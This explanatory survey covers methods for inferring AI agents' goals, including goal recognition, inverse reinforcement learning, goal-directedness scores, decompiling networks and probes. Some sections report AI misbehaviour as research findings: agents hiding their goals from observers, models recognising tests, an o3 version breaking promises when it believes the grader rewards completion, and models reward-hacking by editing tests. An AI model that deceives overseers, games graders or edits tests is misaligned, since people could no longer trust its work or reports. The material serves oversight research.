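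Neural networks can supply parts of the model that are difficult to write by hand. Pereira used networks trained on past observations to predict what each action would do, then ran goal recognition on the learned model. The symbols in this work describe the agent's world and its possible goals, so the task differs from extracting a program from the agent's own network.

Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, combine a planner with a neural network. The planner calculates how much closer each step has brought the agent to each candidate goal, and the network learns from examples how to weigh these figures. For instance, the network can learn to give less weight to early wandering if the agent later heads steadily in one direction. One test used the recorded paths of 489 pedestrians in a shopping street with five possible destinations.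 The combined system was more accurate than either a planner-based method or a neural network alone.

Training the network requires examples labelled with the correct goal. For pedestrians, the place where they left the picture could serve as the label. Investigators usually have no such labels for an AI agent with a hidden goal.

A language model can also propose an interpretation for a logic program to check. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a word game for six players. Five receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. In each round, every player describes their word in one truthful sentence, then they vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins by surviving until two players are left.

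The researchers compared three kinds of player, all based on language models:

- The simplest player described its word and voted without being asked to work out who the others were.
- A second kind of player first inferred each player's role and then chose its description or vote accordingly.
- The neurosymbolic player also guessed the opposing word and used Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking logical proofs, to test whether the other players' descriptions were consistent with its own word. When a player was voted out, it checked its guess against that player's descriptions and revised it.

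As spies, these players won 9.58, 13.75 and 17.08 per cent of their games respectively. All three rates are low, since the spy would survive a third of the time if every vote were random and produced no ties. The neurosymbolic player's advantage cannot be credited to the proof checker alone, because it was also the only player that kept and revised a guess at the opposing word. A spy's victory also depends on how well it blends in, as well as on what it infers about others.

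The "intention" in this game is only whether a player is the spy. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that this comes down to which of two similar words better fits a description. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from the premises, but a language model still has to translate the players' sentences into logic and come up with the possible explanations. If the model leaves out the true explanation, the proof checker cannot recover it.

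### Agents that know they are being watched

The calculation for the delivery robot assumed that the robot was only trying to reach its destination. But an agent that knows about the observer may choose its actions partly to influence what the observer concludes.

A cooperative agent tries to make its goal obvious. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström) describes a method for finding plans that do this, which could help robots that work in teams with people. In the delivery example, a robot bound for the bakery could begin by driving three blocks east. This would not lengthen the trip, but it would raise the probability that the bakery is the goal to 0.80, because a robot bound for the library would need to drive only two blocks east.

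An obstructive agent tries to hide its goal. A robot going to the bakery can do this without lengthening its route by staying on streets that also lead to the library. A robot going to the chemist can drive two blocks north first, which adds four blocks to its trip and reduces the inferred probability of the chemist to 0.02. The formula treats those extra blocks as strong evidence against the chemist, even though the robot drove them to deceive the observer. An investigator who suspected this could add "reach the chemist unnoticed" to the list of goals, but would then have to model what the robot believes about the observer.

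### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Goal recognition can find only goals that are on the list. If the robot is heading for a garage that isn't listed, the formula still divides all the probability among the bakery, the chemist and the library. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list. It searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a score to every situation) under which the agent's behaviour would earn the highest or nearly the highest total score.

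Goals are hard to infer from behaviour because too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero in every situation fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. Doubling every reward also doesn't change what the agent should do. Other ambiguities matter more in practice. In CoinRun, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level fitted the agent's behaviour equally well until the experimenters moved the coin.

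The problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) separates an agent into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. The delivery robot's arrival at the bakery has at least three explanations under this model. The robot may want to be at the bakery and plan well. It may want to avoid the bakery but always choose the action that is worst by its own goals. Or it may want nothing and drive that route out of fixed habit. All three predict the same movements, so no amount of observing the robot's behaviour can tell us which is correct.

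Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the strange combinations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. An investigator also has to make assumptions about how the agent makes mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that the agent in the maze ran out of patience but never worked against its own goal. That assumption is reasonable for a person looking for keys, but nobody knows whether a similar one holds for a language model.

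Experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the investigator change the environment and watch the agent again. If the investigator can freely choose what each action leads to, a few experiments are enough to recover the reward function as fully as behaviour allows. The investigator still cannot detect differences such as a doubling of every reward, because they never affect the agent's choices.

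This result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent chooses optimally in every environment, understands each new environment correctly and keeps the same reward function throughout. As Bellot and colleagues' medical AI showed, a mistaken belief about a changed environment can look like a different goal. A language model may also behave differently because it recognises an unusual environment as a test.

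### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, an investigator can ask how well a particular goal explains its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. They compare two predictions of the agent's choices. One assumes that the agent pursues the goal with whatever degree of competence fits its behaviour best, and the other assumes that it chooses at random:

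goal-directedness = average log-probability of the agent's choices under the goal − average log-probability under random choice

In the simplest example, a mouse has a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing has an average log-probability of −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

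A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure shows that the cheese explains the mouse's movements, but it does not show whether the mouse wants the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. This assumes that agents do not systematically work against their own goals.

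The measure also depends on which possible goals the investigator considers. If goals may concern the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because "do exactly what it did" counts as a goal. The researchers therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. The goal has to concern something that the text brings about. If the investigator overlooks the outcome the model is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

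An agent can also score badly because it lacks the necessary ability, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises for an agent on a grid. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

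goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choice gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model's towers average 16.5, and they would average 18 if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by its possible gain, which is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. A model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

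To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In one experiment, the model had to find the tallest blocks with an imprecise measuring tool. It could measure each block as often as it liked and average the results. Models took many measurements when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model tested took significantly fewer when the estimate was just the first step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on.

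The tests took place in March and April 2025 and used models that are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general tendency and not just the details of one task.

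A low score can have several explanations. A model may fail to work out how the parts of a task fit together, although Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that this was rare. It may also be pursuing another goal. They point out that developers may have trained their models to give short answers or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Their score measures pursuit of only the goal stated in the prompt, so it cannot be used to identify a competing goal from training, even when that goal lowers the score.

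### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model could acquire such a goal through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores its answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, with the grader's approval in place of the end of the level.

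Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two possibilities by changing the model's beliefs. They make two copies of a model. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of programming and the users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. Then both copies write code. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants:

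gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users do not − rate when users prefer it and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so results stay comparable when a style is very rare or very common.

The researchers trained each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preferences as facts. They did this instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests. One model wrote that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that. The training documents never described an AI system acting on the preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

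The documents must say explicitly that the grader and another party disagree, so that the model cannot assume that pleasing one will please the other. In early trials, the team changed the model's beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style, so it looked as if it wanted to please the European Union.

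The team first tried the method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known goal or flaw. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers blame that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The method can therefore miss a goal that a model has learned only weakly.

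They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

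Programming style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
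|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary test under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy. In one run that the paper reproduces, the model noted in its written reasoning that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. A second scenario, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

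The method also picked out models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what a task was meant to require. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the modified gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the modified Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

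The experiment gives stronger grounds for attributing a goal than a record of behaviour alone, because the researchers changed one belief and kept the task the same. However, training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the team did not compare the original and retrained models broadly on unrelated tasks. A model that shows no gap may be indifferent to the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents while working. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model.

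Like goal recognition, the method can only compare goals that researchers have listed. It can show that a model favours the grader over its users, but not that it favours the grader over something the researchers left out. It also doesn't show why the model wants approval. A model that values high scores for their own sake would produce the same gap as one that seeks them only to prevent developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. In principle, a further experiment of the same kind could distinguish them by convincing the model that its scores no longer affect its future training. The gap should then disappear if the model wants approval only to avoid modification.

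## Can a trained network be translated into a program that shows its goal?

Goal recognition uses a symbolic model of the agent's world without examining the agent's internals. A more ambitious idea is to translate the network's own computation into rules or code that a person can read. If the code compared each option with a stored target, an investigator could find the goal in the code, much as an engineer can print the intentions of a BDI agent. Researchers have translated small networks and parts of larger ones in this way.

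### Finite-state machines from game-playing networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted recurrent networks that play Atari games into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation.

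They first recorded a trained game-playing network's memory and its internal summary of the screen over many games. They then trained two small networks to compress these records into codes made of only −1, 0 and 1, and to rebuild the originals from the codes. They inserted these two networks into the game-playing network so that its information had to pass through the codes. If it then played worse, they trained it further to match its original choices. Finally, they listed every code that occurred, noted which codes followed which, and merged interchangeable states.

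On artificial tasks with a known answer, this procedure recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. In Pong, it reduced 373 states to three without losing a point. The Pong machine used no memory, since each observation led to the same action whatever had come before. The machines for Bowling and Freeway did not use what was on the screen. The Freeway machine pressed "up" at every step, and the Bowling machine made a series of opening moves and then repeated a fixed loop.

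In a follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) studied the machines before merging their states, because merging had grouped together screens that looked quite different to a person. One of their Bowling machines did respond to the screen, at five of its 630 states. To test whether these responses mattered, they removed the less common branches one at a time and kept each change if the score held up. By the end, none of the machines for seven Atari games responded to the screen, and they scored as well as before.

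The Pong player chose between similar sequences of moves based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position, which alternated between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by checking whether the temperature is an even number, even though the temperature has nothing to do with getting there.

These versions of the games contained no randomness, so a fixed series of moves always had the same result. In three control tasks that involved chance, the machines still needed their observations after pruning. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, the machine switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold.

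In Bowling, training selected a sequence of moves that scores well, but the player ignores the screen, so it cannot correct its aim if a pin is out of place. It fails the simplest check that Bratman's account suggests, which is whether an agent tries another route when one is blocked. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network pursues the outcome that earns it.

### From hidden states to Python

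A Moore machine is only a table, and the reader still has to work out what its states stand for. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went a step further with MIPS, a system that turns a recurrent network into a short Python program. It works as follows:

1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does, for example by choosing better coordinates for the memory and rounding weights that are almost whole numbers.
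3. It runs the network on many examples and groups the resulting memory states, called hidden states, into clusters.
4. It labels the clusters with bits (zeros and ones) or with whole numbers, which turns the network into a set of lookup tables.
5. It looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python template.

Binary addition is the clearest example. The network receives two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. About 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is the number needed to store two bits. One bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. In the program that MIPS wrote, the output is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Adding 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, goes like this:

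| Position | Digits | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output reads 100 from left to right, which is 4 in binary. This is the addition method children learn at school, and the network learned it from examples alone. The researchers also used a program verifier to prove that the Python code adds any two binary numbers correctly.

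MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning the four pairs of bits to the four clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. A person then recognised one of the variables as a carry, which the network had not labelled. Simplification also affects how much a person can recognise. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has received, MIPS without simplification produced formulas full of constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, it produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them.

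MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given examples of inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures came from translating the networks into programs. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables, so no simple formula fitted the tables. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no separate clusters to label.

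Transformers are harder to translate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a small transformer in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's own. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that a simpler operation can replace the network's normalisation. Its length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace learned operations with simple named ones where they can. They accept the result if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

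The method often produced short, readable programs for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. One program found the most common symbol in a list by counting. The method failed for networks that could not, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks rely on tangled mechanisms that do not resemble a program. An exact translation is thus available in principle, but it is no easier to read than the weights, and it is hard to shorten without losing anything that matters.

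### Programs for attention heads

No one has translated a whole modern language model into a program, but Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to translate attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. Each attention layer contains several heads. For every token, a head computes weights that determine how much information to take from each of the other tokens it can draw on. The researchers wanted a Python function that could predict these weights from the text alone.

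They recorded each head's weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a candidate function. They then showed the model where the function had done best and worst and let it revise the function once. The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

To score a program, the researchers compared its predicted weights with the real ones:

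overlap = sum of the smaller weight in each pair / sum of the larger weight in each pair

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The smaller weights for each token add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, and dividing the first sum by the second gives an overlap of 67 per cent. When each head was matched with the best program in the library, the mean overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. An appendix to the paper gives lower means of 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama.

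The researchers also replaced the models' real weights with the programs, starting with the heads that fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average on the same kind of stories. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models' scores held up with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced.

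Two further results make these figures less impressive. Language models wrote each program to explain one head's behaviour, but the best program for a head was usually written for a different head (in 96 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent for TinyLlama). In TinyLlama, a head's own program had a mean overlap of only 28 per cent. The explanations were therefore mostly poor, and the good scores came from searching a large library for a program that happened to fit.

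Replacing a head without causing damage does not show that the program has captured something important, because some heads did very little. In TinyLlama, deleting the heads that programs fit best did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate give most of their weight to the first token of the text, and Hayes and colleagues think these heads barely matter to the models.

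The programs also cover only part of what a head does. They predict which tokens it takes information from, but the network still determines what information it takes and what later layers do with it. If an agent deleted a file of failed tests, a perfect set of attention programs might show that it had drawn on the word "failed", but not whether it deleted the file to hide the failures.

### "Move right" or "move to the coin"

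Suppose that researchers overcame these problems and produced a short program that matched an agent's every action. CoinRun shows why the program might still suggest the wrong goal. Here are two candidates for the agent that had trained only with the coin at the far right:

- **Move right:** run to the right and jump over anything in the way.
- **Move to the coin:** find the coin, run towards it and jump over anything in the way.

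The two programs press the same buttons on the training levels, so both would match the agent perfectly there. A method that prefers short programs would choose "move right" whether or not that was correct. Telling the programs apart by behaviour requires a level with the coin somewhere else, like the one where the agent ran past it.

An agent's success rate may not show whether it was trying to succeed. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin was often in its path.

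The agent could also have learned "move to the wall", because every training level ended at a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by making the wall permeable. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, which supports "move right". However, the system also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward and guided the agent's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A researcher who translated the critic could conclude that the system valued reaching the wall, while one who translated the component that chose the actions would conclude that it moved right. The coin would appear in neither translation, although it was the only thing that earned a reward.

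Reading a program has one advantage over watching behaviour. If the program describes the network's internal computation and never uses the coin's position, an investigator can predict, without building a new level, that the agent will ignore a coin placed elsewhere. But it is hard to establish that the program describes the computation rather than merely producing the same actions.

### Why a close match is not enough

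Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a network stay accurate in new situations. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, then simplified part of each network by keeping only the main dimensions of its activations or by grouping the activations into clusters. A version with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. A different simplification, which forced the network to attend to one token at a time, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

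Rare behaviour is especially easy to lose. After clearing the first board in Breakout, a player has to press a button to continue. Koul and colleagues' original network did so, but the machine they extracted did not, and its best score was 423 compared with the network's 773. Pruning has the same weakness, because it removes whatever makes no difference on the inputs tested. If an agent pursued a hidden goal only when it found unguarded passwords, and the test inputs contained none, pruning could delete the rules the investigator was looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a simplified stand-in does not show that the original model lacks one.

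*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from recurrent networks so that software can formally verify the machines' behavior. The method fits each machine to the network's decisions on sampled training runs. A proof that the machine never enters a dangerous state therefore applies to the network only where both make the same decisions.

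A stricter test also compares the internal steps. Researchers match each variable in the program to part of the network's activations. They then replace the variable with its value from another input, make the same change in the network by activation patching, and check that both outputs change in the same way. If they do, the program is called a causal abstraction of the network. For the coin programs, researchers could replace the activations matched to "coin position" and see whether the agent changes direction.

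But this test can be made too easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any program that gives the same outputs, if the matching can be as complicated as the researcher likes. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models to a program for working out who receives something in a sentence, although the models had random, untrained weights and could not do the task. On levels with the coin at the right, a sufficiently complicated matching could likewise "find" a coin-seeking program in an agent that only moves right.

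Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matchings, which treat each variable as a set of directions in the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing such a variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A linear matching could miss a goal stored this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the matchings may be.

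### Programs without a goal variable

Even a program that passed the stricter test might not contain an explicit goal. The CartPole machine keeps the pole up by reacting to the pole's velocity and angle, and none of its states stands for "the pole is upright". The machine has a goal in the modest sense, but that goal lies in the combined effect of its rules. Similarly, the rule "move right" contains no reference to the end of the level. To find such a program's goal, an investigator has to work out what its rules achieve in a particular environment, which means studying its behaviour again.

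An agent's strategy can be mixed up with its general skills even when the agent was a program from the start. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), a language model helped to evolve a C program that plays Craftax, a survival game. The program's strategy for reaching the eighth floor was mixed up with its general skills, so the researchers split the program in two to reuse those skills for other objectives. One part handles memory, navigation and crafting. The other is a list of rules in order of priority, with survival and combat at the top and progress through the game below. The researchers required the original and divided versions to choose the same action at every step across many games. The two versions therefore behave alike, but only the divided one has a separate place where a person can read and change the strategy.

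Conversely, a variable called "goal" may have no effect on what the program does, because a programmer can store "collect the coin" in a variable that no other code uses. An investigator has to check which code reads the variable and what would change if its value were different.

### When symbols and networks disagree about meaning

The names in a translated program are also a possible source of error. This problem is best understood in systems that combine neural networks with logic by design. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give a general formula for how these systems draw conclusions. In the simplest case, the network assigns a probability to every combination of facts, and the system adds up the probabilities of the combinations that satisfy a logical rule:

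probability that the rule is satisfied = sum of the network's probabilities for all combinations that satisfy it

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose that a pedestrian is crossing and the light is green. With made-up numbers, one network gives "red light" a probability of 0.1 and "pedestrian" 0.8. Another has learned to register pedestrians as red lights, so its probabilities are the other way round. Treating the two facts as independent gives these results:

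| Combination | Network with correct labels | Network with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Car should stop** | **0.82** | **0.82** |

Training that rewards only correct stopping does not distinguish between these networks. The difference becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light but must stop for pedestrians. The correctly labelled network gives a 0.8 probability that the ambulance should stop, and the other gives 0.1. Anyone who read the rules would conclude that the system stops for pedestrians, because the rules contain the word "pedestrian".

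In an even simpler case, a network is given pictures of three handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that the first two add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by reading every picture as 0. Labelling some pictures by hand would rule this out. Labels for the intermediate concepts are the most direct way to give symbols their intended meanings, but people have to decide which concepts the system needs and then supply the labels.

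### Agents built around explicit symbols

Building symbols into an agent can reveal a mistaken goal when the symbols are accurately labelled. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that process a game in readable stages. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and chooses an action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. On nine Atari games, these agents did about as well as ordinary neural networks or better.

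In Pong, the readable stages exposed a shortcut. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle and ignoring the ball. Ordinary networks had learned this shortcut too, although maps of the screen areas that influenced them looked sensible. When the researchers hid the opponent, an ordinary network could no longer catch the ball. They could correct the readable agent by removing the opponent's position from the relations it used to choose actions.

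This worked because the researchers supplied accurate descriptions of the objects. A network that has to learn its own symbols can give a planner the wrong information. Suppose a delivery robot's planner has the explicit goal "parcel delivered", and a neural network uses camera images to classify whether a parcel has been delivered. If every parcel in training went from the van to a doorstep, the network may have learned to output "delivered" as soon as a parcel leaves the van. The planner would then work correctly towards its stated goal, but the robot would leave parcels in the road.

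The neural part may also choose the actions, with symbolic rules only limiting what it can do. Such a limit, called a shield, checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule, which gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty during training. Marra and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the rules matching what people want and on correct assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield also leaves the network free to pursue any goal that the permitted actions can serve. For example, the software agent could still hide failed test results by leaving them out of its summary, even if a rule stopped it from deleting them.

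## What do a network's activations reveal about its beliefs and plans?

An investigator who cannot translate a network into a program can still ask narrower questions about it. For example, an investigator could ask whether the activations of the software agent that deleted a file of failed test results encoded what the file contained. Investigators usually answer such questions with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

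### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record its activations at a chosen layer and label each recording with the correct answer. The probe learns to predict the labels from the recordings, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the probe on recordings not used in training.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

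probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of their products and b is a constant. When there are more than two possible answers, the probe computes a score for each one, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Such a probe can detect information that the network no longer uses. In the made-up restaurant network from the start, the final list of numbers is (1, −1) for "not good" and (0, 1) for "very good". A probe with weights (8, 0) and a constant of −4 gives a 0.98 probability that the first review contains "not" and a 0.02 probability that the second does. The network needed the first number earlier to reverse "good", but the output stage uses only the second, so changing the first at this point would not affect the prediction.

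A probe may also succeed because of what it has learned itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several ways of checking for this. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Even such a network passes on a good deal of information about its input, so only the improvement over it reflects what the real network learned. Another is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers replace the real labels with random ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising them, and calculate:

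selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a nonlinear probe scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 94 and 70 per cent. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 24 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. Belinkov writes that control tasks work best for properties of single words. How to design one for a whole sentence is less clear, and a plan or a goal presumably raises the same difficulty.

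Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer the most powerful one available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover anything that could be computed from the network's input. If a network merely passed on the position in a chess game, such a probe could compute the best move itself. A linear probe is much less likely to do so, but it will miss information stored in a more complicated form, so its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

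These controls still do not show that the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a property never varied, so the networks had no use for it. Probes could still learn to predict the property. The direct test is to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Such tests have had mixed results. One team used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. Another team deleted the directions that linear probes relied on, and found that removing easily decoded information did not always harm the model's predictions much.

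Probes also can't find a hidden goal that nobody has thought of, because researchers must choose in advance which property to probe for.

### The Othello network

The best-known example of a decoded state that controls behaviour comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

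In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of the squares played, never the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

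They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe outperformed the linear one by at most about a point on the untrained network, so its greater power alone does not explain its success on the trained network.

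To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors every illegal move it predicted and every legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked equally well on 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game, where the network could not have been relying on familiar positions.

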